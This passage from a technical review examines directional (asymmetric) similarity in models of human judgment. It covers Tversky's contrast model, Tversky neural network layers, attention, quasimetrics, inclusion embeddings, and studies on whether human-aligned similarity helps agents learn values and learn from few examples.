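Even a perfectly matched comparison would miss some asymmetries, because a bias that depends only on the query cancels when the model compares two references. In the earlier example, the similarity of North Korea to China was 12.7 and the reverse was 11.7. Subtracting 1 from every score with North Korea as the query removes this asymmetry without changing any predicted choice. Researchers therefore can't infer the size of a pair's asymmetry from the skew part of a matrix fitted to triplets.

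A bias of the reference does affect choices, since it raises one option's score relative to the other's. But a symmetric dot product already contains such a bias, as this identity shows:

q·r = ½(|q|² + |r|² − |q − r|²).

Here q is the query, r is a reference, |q| and |r| are the lengths of their vectors, and |q − r| is the distance between them. The query's length is the same for both references, so it cancels. The remaining preference is for references close to the query, with a bonus of ½|r|² for long ones.

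Suppose the query is North Korea, at (1, 2), and the references are China, at (4, 3), and Vietnam, at (1, 3). Vietnam is much closer, at a distance of 1 rather than 3.16, but China's bonus is 12.5 and Vietnam's is 5. Subtracting half of each squared distance leaves 7.5 for China and 4.5 for Vietnam, so China has the larger dot product. A dot product can therefore make a prominent item a common choice without being directional. The bonus disappears only if all the vectors are equally long. *Adaptive Regularization for Weight Matrices* (2012) makes the same point about bilinear similarity, which is equivalent to a distance when all vectors have the same length as measured by W.

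The symmetric bird model was a dot product of transformed embeddings, so it could already favour some references in this way. If people's asymmetries came entirely from item biases, as those predicted by the additive version of Tversky's contrast model do, the symmetric model could in principle have fitted the choices as well as the unconstrained one. A real advantage for the unconstrained model would have to come from asymmetries specific to particular pairs, rather than from a general tendency to find obscure things more similar to prominent ones than the reverse.

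Triplets can reveal pair-specific asymmetries without any embeddings, as in the cycle of choices between "cat", "rat" and "meow". The percentages behind the choices allow a more sensitive test. For any three items, a symmetric score satisfies

[s(a,b) − s(a,c)] + [s(b,c) − s(b,a)] + [s(c,a) − s(c,b)] = 0,

because every similarity appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Each bracket compares two references for the same query, which is what a triplet judgment does. If choices follow the logistic rule, each bracket is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one reference over the other, so the three odds must multiply to 1.

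Suppose that 70% of participants choose b over c when a is the query, and 60% choose c over a when b is the query. The odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, and their product is 3.5. With a symmetric score, the odds of choosing a over b when c is the query must then be 1 to 3.5, which means about 22% of participants choose a. If 50% chose a, and the sample were large enough to rule out chance, no symmetric score could explain the results under this rule. Item biases wouldn't help, since they cancel when the three log odds are added.

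This test needs several judgments of the same three items with each one as the query, and the bird data may contain very few such sets. The 208 images form about 1.48 million sets of three, each with three possible queries, and the 112,784 constraints cover at most 2.5% of these combinations. If the constraints were sampled at random, only about two dozen sets would appear with all three queries, most with a single judgment per query. The fitted model has to infer any asymmetry from longer chains of comparisons and from resemblances between images, so the result depends heavily on how the model generalises.

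### Whether the query is the subject or the referent

A triplet doesn't specify which image is the subject of the comparison and which is the referent. Attarian and colleagues describe participants as choosing the reference most similar to the query, which makes the references the subjects and the query the referent. But they introduce their model by asking whether the query is more similar to one reference or the other, which makes the query the subject. A participant looking at photographs could compare them in either direction. The display might favour treating the query as the referent, because the query stays in place while the participant considers the alternatives, much like the fixed stimulus on Rosch's board.

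The direction of any asymmetry is therefore uncertain. Even if the fitted score were reliably higher with a cardinal as the query and a sparrow as the reference, we couldn't say whether people find cardinals more similar to sparrows than sparrows to cardinals, or the reverse. The study also didn't measure which birds participants found more prominent, so it can't test Tversky's prediction about prominence.

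Attarian and colleagues suggest that people interpret an image differently depending on its role. Their example is someone who thinks about leadership when comparing North Korea to China and about size when comparing China to North Korea. A bilinear similarity can represent something like this. Multiplying the query by W produces a list of weights, and the score is the weighted sum of the reference's entries. A bright red query could make colour count for more, and a query with an unusual beak could do the same for shape. This is a plausible account of how people choose between photographs, but it attributes the asymmetry to what the query makes people look for, not to one bird being more prominent than another.

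### Later models of human choices

More recent methods predict human choices better, but the main ones keep the comparison symmetric. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted transforms to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices about photographs of everyday objects. If each row of X is an image's embedding and W is the transform, their table of similarities is XWW^T X^T. The matrix WW^T is symmetric and positive semidefinite for any W, so they could not have found an asymmetry, and odd-one-out choices would not have revealed one anyway.

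Their results are still relevant, because they show how easily a flexible fit can mislead. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and tested whether prediction accuracy identifies the right one:

1. They fitted a transform to each network so that it predicted the human choices as well as possible.
2. They used one fitted network to simulate participants' choices, with as much randomness as real people show.
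3. They fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch.
4. They checked whether the network that had produced the choices predicted new ones best.

With full matrices, the network that generated the simulated choices predicted held-out choices best less than 80% of the time, even after training on 4.2 million choices. With 100,000 choices, close to the size of the bird data, it did so less than half the time. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time, so accuracy gives some information about which network is right. But the errors were systematic, and one network often predicted best when another had generated the data. Restricting the transforms made the right network easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan did not compare symmetric with directional scores, so we can't tell from their percentages how often that comparison would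 give the wrong answer. Their results do show that higher accuracy on held-out choices is not enough to establish that a model has the right structure.

Their study also gives a reason to be careful with the figure of 90.3%. When 30 people judged the same odd-one-out triplets, each person agreed with the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time. That task has three options and more varied images, so the bird task probably has a higher ceiling. Attarian and colleagues don't report a ceiling, so it is hard to tell how much of their model's accuracy reflects shared judgments and how much reflects the choices of particular participants. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which tests a similarity measure that users can steer with text towards aspects such as the position of a cup's handle, includes a simple measure of agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen responses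 to the same question match. If votes split 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, the probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%.

Roads and Mozer returned to the problem with Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used a much larger set of trials in which participants saw a query surrounded by eight references and chose the two most similar to it. They treated the query as context for comparing the references with one another, instead of scoring it against each reference. The model receives the two chosen images and one rejected image, and has to identify the rejected one as the odd one out.

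For each context image c, a small network produces a matrix A_c, and the similarity of images i and j is x_i^T A_c x_j. The researchers required A_c to be symmetric and positive semidefinite, so swapping i and j within a given context doesn't change their similarity. The context can still change which image is the odd one out. For example, given a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, a model with a fixed transform picks the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When the context image is a deer, people and the context-sensitive model both pick the canoe.

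Using context improved accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed transform for all six networks the researchers tested. For one version of SigLIP, accuracy was 57.1% with the original embeddings, 59.5% with a fixed transform and 68.5% with context. Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the triplets. They assumed that the two images a participant chose as similar to the query are also the most similar to each other, which the original task doesn't imply. If both chosen images resemble the query, a model that uses the query has a clear advantage in identifying the third image.

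The result nevertheless offers another explanation for the bird data. If the query changes which features matter, similarity can depend on direction even though the matrix for each context is symmetric. Scoring a query q against a reference r would use A_q, the reverse comparison would use A_r, and the two scores would generally differ. An unconstrained W could pick up some of this effect. Born and colleagues did not test that possibility, but they suggest that Tversky's asymmetries should matter for tasks where people compare items with a reference image.

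### An experiment that could settle the question

In a better experiment, several participants would judge each set of three images with each image as the query, so that researchers could multiply the odds before fitting any model. The instructions would have to specify the direction of comparison, for example by asking some participants which reference the query is more similar to and others which reference is more similar to the query. Because triplets can't reveal item biases, other participants would rate the similarity of the same pairs in one order or the other. A separate group would judge which image in each pair is more prominent.

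The researchers would then fit four scores to the triplets: one symmetric and positive semidefinite, one symmetric without that restriction, one symmetric with an added bias for each reference, and one unconstrained. All four would need the same embeddings and starting point, but the researchers would tune learning rates and penalties separately for each, using data not in the final test. The final test would hold out whole trials and, in a harder version, whole species.

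Avitan and Golan's method could be used to estimate how large an advantage the unconstrained model would have by chance. The researchers would simulate choices from the best symmetric model, using the same trials and the same amount of disagreement between participants, and fit all four scores to the simulated data. If the unconstrained model had as large an advantage on the simulated choices as on the real ones, its advantage on the real choices would not be evidence of human asymmetry.

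If the asymmetric transform won by a clearly larger margin, the researchers could check whether the asymmetries it had learned also appear in new participants' choices. For each set of three images, the fitted W predicts the product of the three odds. If these predictions matched the measured products for images left out of training, that would be good evidence that people's choices contain pair-specific asymmetries. If the products stayed close to 1 but the ratings still depended on order, item biases would be the better explanation, and a symmetric embedding with one extra number per item would be enough.

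## Networks and distances designed to be directional

The bilinear scores fitted to choices about birds could be directional but did not have to be. Other methods start from a comparison function that treats its two inputs differently. Most serve purposes other than predicting similarity judgments, such as classifying images, planning a route or recording that a dog is a kind of animal.

### A layer based on the contrast model

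Tversky's contrast model compares sets of features, while neural networks work with vectors. Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, connect the two with a feature bank, a list of vectors f₁, f₂, … that the network learns along with its other weights. The dot product x·f_k is the strength of feature k in item x. If it is positive, x has the feature, and otherwise x lacks it. The same item is therefore both a vector x and a set of features:

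X = {f_k : x·f_k > 0}.

Nobody has to list the features by hand, as Tversky's participants did for vehicles. The salience of an item is the sum of its positive strengths.

Networks are usually trained by changing each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. This works poorly with sets of features, because a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change which features are in the set, and so doesn't change the error. Adding up the features' strengths instead of counting the features solves most of this problem, because the strengths change slightly whenever the weights do.

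Suppose that n = (1, 2) and c = (4, 3) again stand for North Korea and China, and that the bank contains four features.

| Feature vector | Strength in North Korea | Strength in China | Type of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | Shared |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | Shared |
| (3, −2) | −1 | 6 | China only |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | North Korea only |

A shared feature has two strengths, which the model must combine into one number. *Tversky Neural Networks* offers several rules for this, including the product of the two and the smaller of the two. If we take the smaller, the shared features are worth 1 + 2 = 3. China's distinctive feature is worth 6 and North Korea's is worth 1. With the same weights as before (θ = 1, α = 0.7, β = 0.3), the contrast model gives:

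- North Korea to China: 3 − 0.7×1 − 0.3×6 = 0.5
- China to North Korea: 3 − 0.7×6 − 0.3×1 = −1.5

In the real model, θ, α and β are also learned.

This example uses the ignorematch rule, which leaves shared features out of the differences. The alternative, substractmatch, also penalises differences in the strength of a shared feature. The choice affects which asymmetries the model can produce. Under substractmatch, China's extra strength on the two shared features (3 and 1) counts as distinctive, so its distinctive total rises to 10, while North Korea's stays at 1. The gap of 9 equals the difference between their saliences, 13 and 4. The same holds for any pair, so the asymmetry is an item bias, as in the additive contrast model. Under ignorematch, the gap is 5 and depends on which features the two countries share. The asymmetries between three items then don't have to cancel around a loop,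 so the model can represent asymmetries specific to particular pairs.

Doumbouya and colleagues use this similarity to replace the linear layer, a standard part of neural networks that takes the dot product of its input with one weight vector per output. Their replacement, the Tversky projection layer, learns a prototype for each output and computes how similar the input is to each prototype. In a bird classifier, a photograph would get one score for its similarity to the cardinal prototype and another for its similarity to the sparrow prototype. The photograph is always the subject and the prototype is always the referent, so the layer never computes how similar a prototype is to the photograph.

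### Results on images and text

The experiments compare networks that have Tversky layers with the same networks using linear layers. The researchers trained the image network ResNet-50 on photographs of North American birds (NABirds) and on handwritten digits (MNIST). They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of English. GPT-2's score is perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. The table combines figures from the poster by Doumbouya and colleagues with figures from an online summary of *Tversky Neural Networks*.

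| Task | Linear layers | Tversky layers |
|---|---|---|
| NABirds accuracy, trained from scratch | 62.84% | 65.20% |
| NABirds accuracy, starting from a pretrained network | 82.37% | 82.96% |
| MNIST accuracy, trained from scratch | 99.54% | 99.56% |
| GPT-2 perplexity, from scratch, same word vectors for input and output | 112.81 (124 million parameters) | 103.99 (81 million) |
| GPT-2 perplexity, from scratch, separate word vectors | 111.79 (163 million) | 98.22 (117 million) |
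| GPT-2 perplexity, pretrained, only the output layer replaced | 30.52 (163 million) | 28.33 (176 million) |
| GPT-2 perplexity, pretrained, same word vectors for input and output | 18.31 | 18.62 |

When the network is trained from scratch, the improvement on birds is well outside the margins for the two figures (±0.45 and ±0.26). It shrinks to about half a point when the network starts from pretrained weights, which is how most people would train a bird classifier.

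The first version of *Tversky Neural Networks*, from June 2025, reported that the Tversky layer's accuracy on NABirds was 24.7% higher than the linear layer's in relative terms, with a pretrained network frozen and only the last layer trained. That result is no longer good evidence for the method. The abstract of the conference version instead reports the gain of 2.36 percentage points for a network trained from scratch. According to the paper's online summary, the Tversky layer now does slightly worse than the linear layer on a frozen network, 38.73 against 40.25, though the summary doesn't name the dataset.

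GPT-2 needs fewer parameters because many of its Tversky layers share one feature bank. The gain in perplexity is harder to interpret. A model with a perplexity above 100 has learned far less than the pretrained one, and a million words is very little text for a network of this size, so the smaller model may overfit less. The search also favoured the Tversky layers, because in the June 2025 version their reported perplexity was the best of well over a hundred combinations of settings, while the linear model had only one.

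None of these gains can be attributed to asymmetry, because Tversky layers differ from linear layers in other ways too. For example, a single Tversky layer can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but a single linear layer can't. This extra flexibility might improve a classifier even if its similarities were symmetric. A fairer control would be a Tversky layer with α and β forced to be equal, which would keep the feature bank, the prototypes and the non-linearity but remove the asymmetry.

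There is little independent evidence on Tversky layers. Blackroot, in *Tversky All Test 100MIsh*, describes a hobbyist's language model that uses them, with 90.8 million parameters and a more modern design than GPT-2. Its final loss was about 2, compared with about 2.2 for a version with linear layers, and Blackroot calls the two "on par". The comparison is informal and the figures are rounded, so it is better evidence that Tversky layers can work in a language model than that they are superior.

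Blackroot's practical difficulties are more informative. The original yes-or-no test for whether an item has a feature trained worse than a smooth approximation, and sometimes left parts of the network permanently inactive. This is plausible because, under ignorematch, a feature stops counting as distinctive of North Korea as soon as its strength in China rises above zero, so the score can jump. Substractmatch was impractical in Blackroot's implementation because the output layer alone would have needed about 16.5 terabytes of memory for intermediate results. Poor starting values could also ruin the whole network. Verskyt, a third-party code library, now provides the layer as a replacement for a linear one, so others can run larger tests fairly easily.

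### The learned weights and human judgments

In the June 2025 version, a ResNet-50 trained on NABirds learned a larger α than β. Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts this for people, since α is the weight on the subject's distinctive features. Blackroot's model isn't a second confirmation, because Blackroot set α above β before training.

A classifier could learn these weights for reasons unrelated to how people compare things. Its predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. Suppose a photograph's features total 10 units, of which it shares 6 with the cardinal prototype and 4 with the sparrow prototype. Its distinctive features then total 4 units in the comparison with the cardinal and 6 in the comparison with the sparrow, so the penalties are 4α and 6α, and the cardinal gains an advantage of 2α. It would gain the same advantage if the layer replaced this penalty with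 a reward of α for each unit of shared features. In the last layer of a classifier, α therefore acts as a second reward for shared features, alongside θ.

The other weight, β, penalises a prototype for features that the photograph lacks, and prototypes tend to have many of these. The learned prototype for a handwritten 7 had both a serif at the upper left and a stroke through the middle, but plenty of 7s have neither. A large β would lower the correct prototype's score for those 7s. So there is good reason to keep β small and α large in a classifier, even if people give equal weight to the distinctive features of both items.

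The network's training data also included no human similarity judgments, only bird species, digits and words of text. Doumbouya and colleagues expect Canada to be more similar to the USA than the USA is to Canada, but they offer this as an illustration of asymmetry, not a result. The summary of *Tversky Neural Networks* lists a comparison with datasets of human similarity judgments as future work.

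The network might not do well in that comparison. With α well above β, it would predict higher similarity whenever the more salient item is the referent, but in the largest replication with countries, the average difference between the two orders was almost zero. A network that follows Tversky's theory closely could therefore predict people's ratings less accurately than a symmetric one, although it might do better on confusions between letters.

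Doumbouya and colleagues argue that the features also make a network easier to interpret. Their poster illustrates this with set operations on words. The features that "like" has and "love" lacks pick out words such as "akin", "resembling" and "analogous", while those that "love" has and "like" lacks pick out "passion", "marriage" and "devotion", so the operation separates the two meanings of "like". The learned digit prototypes look like pen strokes, whereas the weights of the linear layer look like texture. The features help with interpreting the last layer of a network, but the layers below, which produce the vectors, remain as hard to understand as before. And features that people can recognise aren't necessarily the ones they use when they compare two things.

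### Attention

The GPT-2 model with linear layers was not a symmetric network to begin with. Like other transformers, it compares tokens through attention, which is a directional bilinear similarity. For tokens with embeddings x and y, the score is

s(x,y) = (Qx)·(Ky) / √d = x^T Q^T K y / √d.

The matrix Q turns x into a query, which represents the information this token needs from the others. K turns y into a key, which represents the information that token can provide. d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The Tversky version of GPT-2 kept this comparison but replaced the layers that process the output of attention and the layer that predicts the next word. Any improvement was therefore over a network that already made directional comparisons in every block.

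Like attention, *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* gets a directional measure from a symmetric score, cosine, by changing the score's inputs. To measure how much one source contributed to a text, it first removes the words that this source shares with a second source. Exchanging the two sources changes which words remain, and therefore the score. But this asymmetry is between two sources of the same text, not between the subject and referent of a comparison.

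Attention scores would be a poor substitute for similarity ratings, even though they are directional. For each query, the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the weights, so training doesn't determine that amount, just as triplet judgments don't determine a bias of the query. In GPT-2, a token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If "North Korea" comes before "China" in a sentence, the network uses the scores with China as the query and North Korea as the key, but never the reverse.

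### Travel costs and quasimetrics

A quasimetric obeys the triangle inequality but may give different distances in the two directions, as when it takes longer to walk up a hill than down it. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) constructs one by learning an embedding φ and measuring the displacement from one point to the other:

d(x,y) = ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖.

The double bars here stand for a learned length that, unlike ordinary length, can differ between a displacement and its reverse. If the embedding is height, and each unit counts as 3 going up and 1 going down, the distance from a valley to a summit 2 units above it is 6, and the distance from the summit to the valley is 2. The triangle inequality still holds, because the displacement from x to z is the sum of the displacements from x to y and from y to z, and the learned length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the learned lengths.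 An unrestricted neural network in place of the double bars would not guarantee this.

*Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses quasimetric embeddings to represent the smallest number of actions an agent needs to get from one state to another. An action such as dropping a glass may be hard to undo, so this number can depend heavily on direction. The distance function satisfies the triangle inequality for any embedding, so the learning algorithm doesn't have to enforce it separately, which would require more computation than any other step. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, mention learning causal relations as another use. Their interval quasimetric embeddings outperformed earlier quasimetric models in three experiments.

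Quasimetrics can represent cycles, which item biases can't. For example, on a one-way ring road through three towns, driving from each town to the next takes one stage and driving back takes two.

But the triangle inequality suits travel better than it suits similarity. A traveller can always go from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba, so the cheapest route can't cost more than those two trips combined. Tversky's example of the same three countries suggests that similarities don't combine this way, since Jamaica resembles Cuba and Cuba resembles Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike. A quasimetric therefore keeps the triangle inequality, which the example calls into question, and relaxes symmetry, which average ratings of countries nearly satisfy.

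### Embeddings for "is a kind of"

Another family of directional embeddings represents inclusion, such as the fact that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Three common versions differ in how they represent a word.

- **Order embeddings** use a point for each word. A word x counts as a kind of y if every entry of x is at least as large as the matching entry of y. The penalty for breaking this rule is E(x,y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖², which adds up the squares of the shortfalls.
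- **Box embeddings** use a rectangular region for each word. The score is the share of x's box that lies inside y's box, vol(X∩Y) / vol(X).
- **Gaussian embeddings** use a bell-shaped probability distribution for each word, with a wider spread for more general words. One directional measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)] dt, which is small when q gives high probability to the places where p does.

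The table gives a worked example for "dog" and "animal" with made-up values. A lower number means a better fit for order and Gaussian embeddings, but a worse fit for box embeddings.

| Embedding | Dog | Animal | "A dog is an animal" | "An animal is a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Box | Area 2, inside the animal box | Area 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian | Standard deviation 1 | Same centre, standard deviation 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

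The box score has the same form as Tversky's ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0, if area replaces salience. Its asymmetry is therefore an item bias that depends only on the areas of the two boxes.

Despite this resemblance, inclusion and similarity are different relations. Sponges and dogs are both animals, so a correct inclusion score is perfect for both, although most people would presumably find a dog more similar to their idea of an animal. Neither North Korea nor China is a kind of the other, so facts about categories alone don't determine a direction for the pair. A model could use the same mathematics to represent similarity by giving China a larger box because people know more about it. North Korea would then be more similar to China than the reverse, as Tversky claimed. But the box sizes would have to come from people's judgments about the two countries, since lists of categories don't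 include that information.

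## Experiments on human-like representations and learning values

Directional similarity can matter for value learning only if similarity matters at all. Several research groups have tested whether a system learns faster, or generalizes better, when its similarities match people's, and most found that it does. All of them used symmetric similarities, so their experiments can show how much symmetric alignment helps, but not whether adding direction would help.

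### Learning which actions people object to

Wynn and colleagues turned their example of the candy-stealing robot into a simple game. The player is a learning program called the agent. It has only a table of how similar each action is to every other, with no descriptions of the actions, and it has to learn from feedback which actions people approve of.

The game used 50 short descriptions of actions adapted from a dataset of moral judgments, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Twenty participants rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and other groups of 20 rated nine further qualities, including honesty, fairness and difficulty. Another 200 participants rated the similarity of pairs of actions. Wynn and colleagues "assume symmetry in similarity judgments", so they collected one set of ratings for each of the 1,225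 pairs rather than one for each order.

The game has two phases:

1. **Learning.** In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent sees 10 actions drawn from a set of 25 and picks one. It receives a reward close to that action's human rating and uses the similarity table to update its estimates for the other actions.
2. **Generalization.** The agent chooses among the other 25 actions, using what it has learned but no longer updating its estimates.

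To vary alignment, Wynn and colleagues gave the agent similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They ran the game 100 times with each model and correlated alignment with the agent's average reward and with how often it chose a "bad" action (one rated below 50). The table below gives the results for five of the ten qualities. Human-like similarities helped where the correlation is positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

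| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped most with new actions. While learning about morality and integrity, better-aligned agents chose more bad actions, but Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly rated just under 50 and that the same agents chose far fewer of the worst actions. Alignment didn't help agents generalize about difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

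The evidence is weaker than the significance levels suggest. Wynn and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for nearly all the correlations, including some as small as 0.13. A correlation of 0.13 across 20 models would be far from significant, so they presumably counted every run as a separate observation. Runs with the same model share one similarity table, so extra runs add little evidence about alignment.

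Wynn and colleagues also ran a more convincing experiment. They shifted each language model's table of similarities step by step towards the human one, and the agent's performance improved for every model. Only the table changed, so the change in similarities must have caused the improvement.

They also tested whether human similarities help regardless of the task, using a second similarity table based on the number of characters in each description. When the reward was morality, the agent with the human table averaged 71.3 on new actions and chose about 18 bad ones in 1,000 rounds. With the length table, it averaged 51.6 and chose 438 bad ones. When the reward was length, the agent with the length table did better during learning (80.4 against 70.2) but worse on new actions (44.3 against 48.3).

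People may have considered right and wrong when they rated how similar two actions were. If so, the table of their ratings already contained some of what the agent had to learn. This was true by design in an earlier simulation, where Wynn and colleagues calculated the similarities from the moral scores, then replaced some of the scores with random ones. The agent's performance fell as the table got worse, and below a certain level of alignment it did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

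The results may also matter less for today's language models than for the simple agent. When nine language models played a text version of the game, the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.10. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action, leaving little room for improvement.

### Why kernel methods need symmetric similarities

The agent's learning method is also better suited to symmetric ratings. It uses a kernel, a similarity function that determines how much feedback on one item changes the prediction for another. Wynn and colleagues analyse Gaussian process regression, a kernel method that predicts unknown values from known ones.

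Suppose that the agent knows the scores of two actions, y₀ and y₁, measured as differences from the average. Both have similarity g to a new action and similarity p to each other, and every action has similarity 1 to itself. The predicted score of the new action is

g(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + p).

If stealing candy scores −40, refusing to pay a taxi driver scores −20, g is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.6 × (−40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5) = −24. The denominator includes p because the second known action adds less information the more similar it is to the first.

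An agent that wrongly set g to 0.3 would predict −12, which is off by 12 points. An error of the same size in p, setting it to 0.2, would give −30, which is off by only 6. Wynn and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that errors in the similarities between known and new actions matter more than errors in the similarities among known actions, and their data support this. For morality, reward on new actions had a correlation of 0.77 with alignment on pairs of one known and one new action, compared with 0.50 for alignment on pairs of known actions.

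A Gaussian process treats the similarity of two actions as the covariance of their unknown scores, which measures how much the scores tend to be high or low together. The covariance of a with b is by definition the same as the covariance of b with a, so the table of similarities must be symmetric. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the scores can have a negative variance.

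Human judgments can break the second rule even if they are symmetric. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between Jamaica and Cuba, 0.9 between Cuba and Russia, and 0 between Jamaica and Russia. If each country has an unknown score with variance 1, and the similarities are the covariances between scores, then the variance of Jamaica's score minus Cuba's plus Russia's would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, but a variance can't be negative.

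Kernel regression, which Wynn and colleagues used with the human data, has the same requirements for a different reason. It assumes that the similarity of two items is the dot product of two hidden vectors and that the same rule produces both vectors, so the similarity is the same in either order.

Simply entering directional similarities into a kernel method may achieve nothing. He, He and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Asymmetric Kernels*, demonstrate this for the support vector machine, a widely used classifier. Its training depends on the similarity table K only through the expression α^T K α, where α is a list of weights, and

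α^T K α = α^T [(K + K^T)/2] α.

If robbery has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and stealing candy has a similarity of 0.5 to robbery, only the sum of the two values affects training, so the result is the same as if both were 0.65.

Researchers usually make directional similarities symmetric before using them. They can average the two directions, or multiply the similarity matrix K by its transpose (K^T K), which makes two items similar if the same other items are similar to both. Unlike the average, the product is always positive semidefinite. Both methods discard the direction of the original similarities.

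He and colleagues instead change the method, giving each item two hidden vectors, one for each role in a comparison, much as word2vec does for words. They then train two classifiers together. One uses the similarities of a new item to the known items, the other uses the similarities of the known items to the new one, and the final prediction is the average of their outputs.

The method worked well where the direction of similarity carried information. On photographs from ten categories, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for a comparable method that used symmetric similarities. On a network of products that people buy together, the scores were 0.87 and 0.62. Results were mixed on eight general-purpose datasets, where there was no particular reason to expect direction to matter.

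None of these datasets contained human similarity judgments. He and colleagues' method also sorts items into classes, so it would need adapting to predict moral scores. But they report that it needs no more computation than the symmetric version. Standard kernel methods require symmetric similarities, but other methods can learn from asymmetric ones.

### Robot rewards from similarity queries

Symmetric similarities are also common where no kernel requires them. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) used people's similarity judgments to help a robot arm learn how they want it to carry a cup of coffee. One person may want the cup kept low over the table, and another may want it away from a laptop. Both preferences depend on the same few features of the robot's movement, so the robot learned those features first and each person's preferences afterwards.

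To teach the features, a person watches three movements and picks the two that are most similar. A neural network turns each movement into an embedding, and training brings the chosen pair together and pushes the third movement away. For a movement A, its chosen partner P and the rejected movement N, the penalty is

max(d(A,P) − d(A,N) + m, 0),

where d is squared Euclidean distance and m is a safety margin. With distances of 2 and 2.5 and a margin of 1, for example, the penalty is 0.5, and it disappears once N is at least 1 unit further from A than P is.

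This formula compares the other items with A, but the person doesn't say which of the two chosen movements should be A. Bobu and colleagues therefore apply the penalty twice, once with each chosen movement as A. Both the question and the distance are symmetric, so the robot could not have learned a directional similarity.

In simulations, embeddings learned from 1,000 similarity queries predicted new preferences better than embeddings learned without human input or from preferences alone. With 100 queries, the method did no better than chance in the robot-arm simulation unless the network had some other training first. The simulated people judged similarity by distance between features, so their answers were symmetric.

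Ten real people then answered 100 similarity queries each, followed by 100 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The embeddings trained on their similarity judgments were about twice as good at predicting the relevant features as those of an untrained network. They also led to better predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.02), including the preferences of a person whose similarity judgments the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.04).

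This is direct evidence that similarity judgments can help a system learn what people want, but the task was easier than it would be in a home. Only two features mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers described both to the participants beforehand. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. An untrained network is also a weak baseline, although it was the best of the realistic alternatives in their simulations.

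### Learning from few examples

Human-like similarities might also help a system learn from a few examples. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studies this theoretically and in 491 image networks.

In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to this object or to that one?" If the student's own representation would give the opposite answer to a fraction ε of such questions, each answer conveys

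1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no disagreement, that is 1 bit. At 10% disagreement it is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 50% it is 0. At 90% it is back to 0.53, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the slowest learning at medium alignment.

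To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each network's alignment with humans as the Pearson correlation between its similarities and more than 425,000 human judgments of images. The table compares the five most aligned networks, the five closest to average and the five least aligned. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
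|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The most aligned networks also learned new categories best from a few examples, and the results across all 491 networks showed some sign of the predicted U shape. This only partly supports the theory, because the theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement, while the statistical test measured distance from the networks' average alignment, which may differ from that point. The good results at low alignment may also be due more to network design, since one family of networks, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from a few examples.

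Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared existing networks, so they couldn't rule out that something else makes a network both human-like and good at learning. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead changed how closely networks align with people. They fitted a large image network to people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate human-like choices about a much larger set of images, and trained other networks on these choices.

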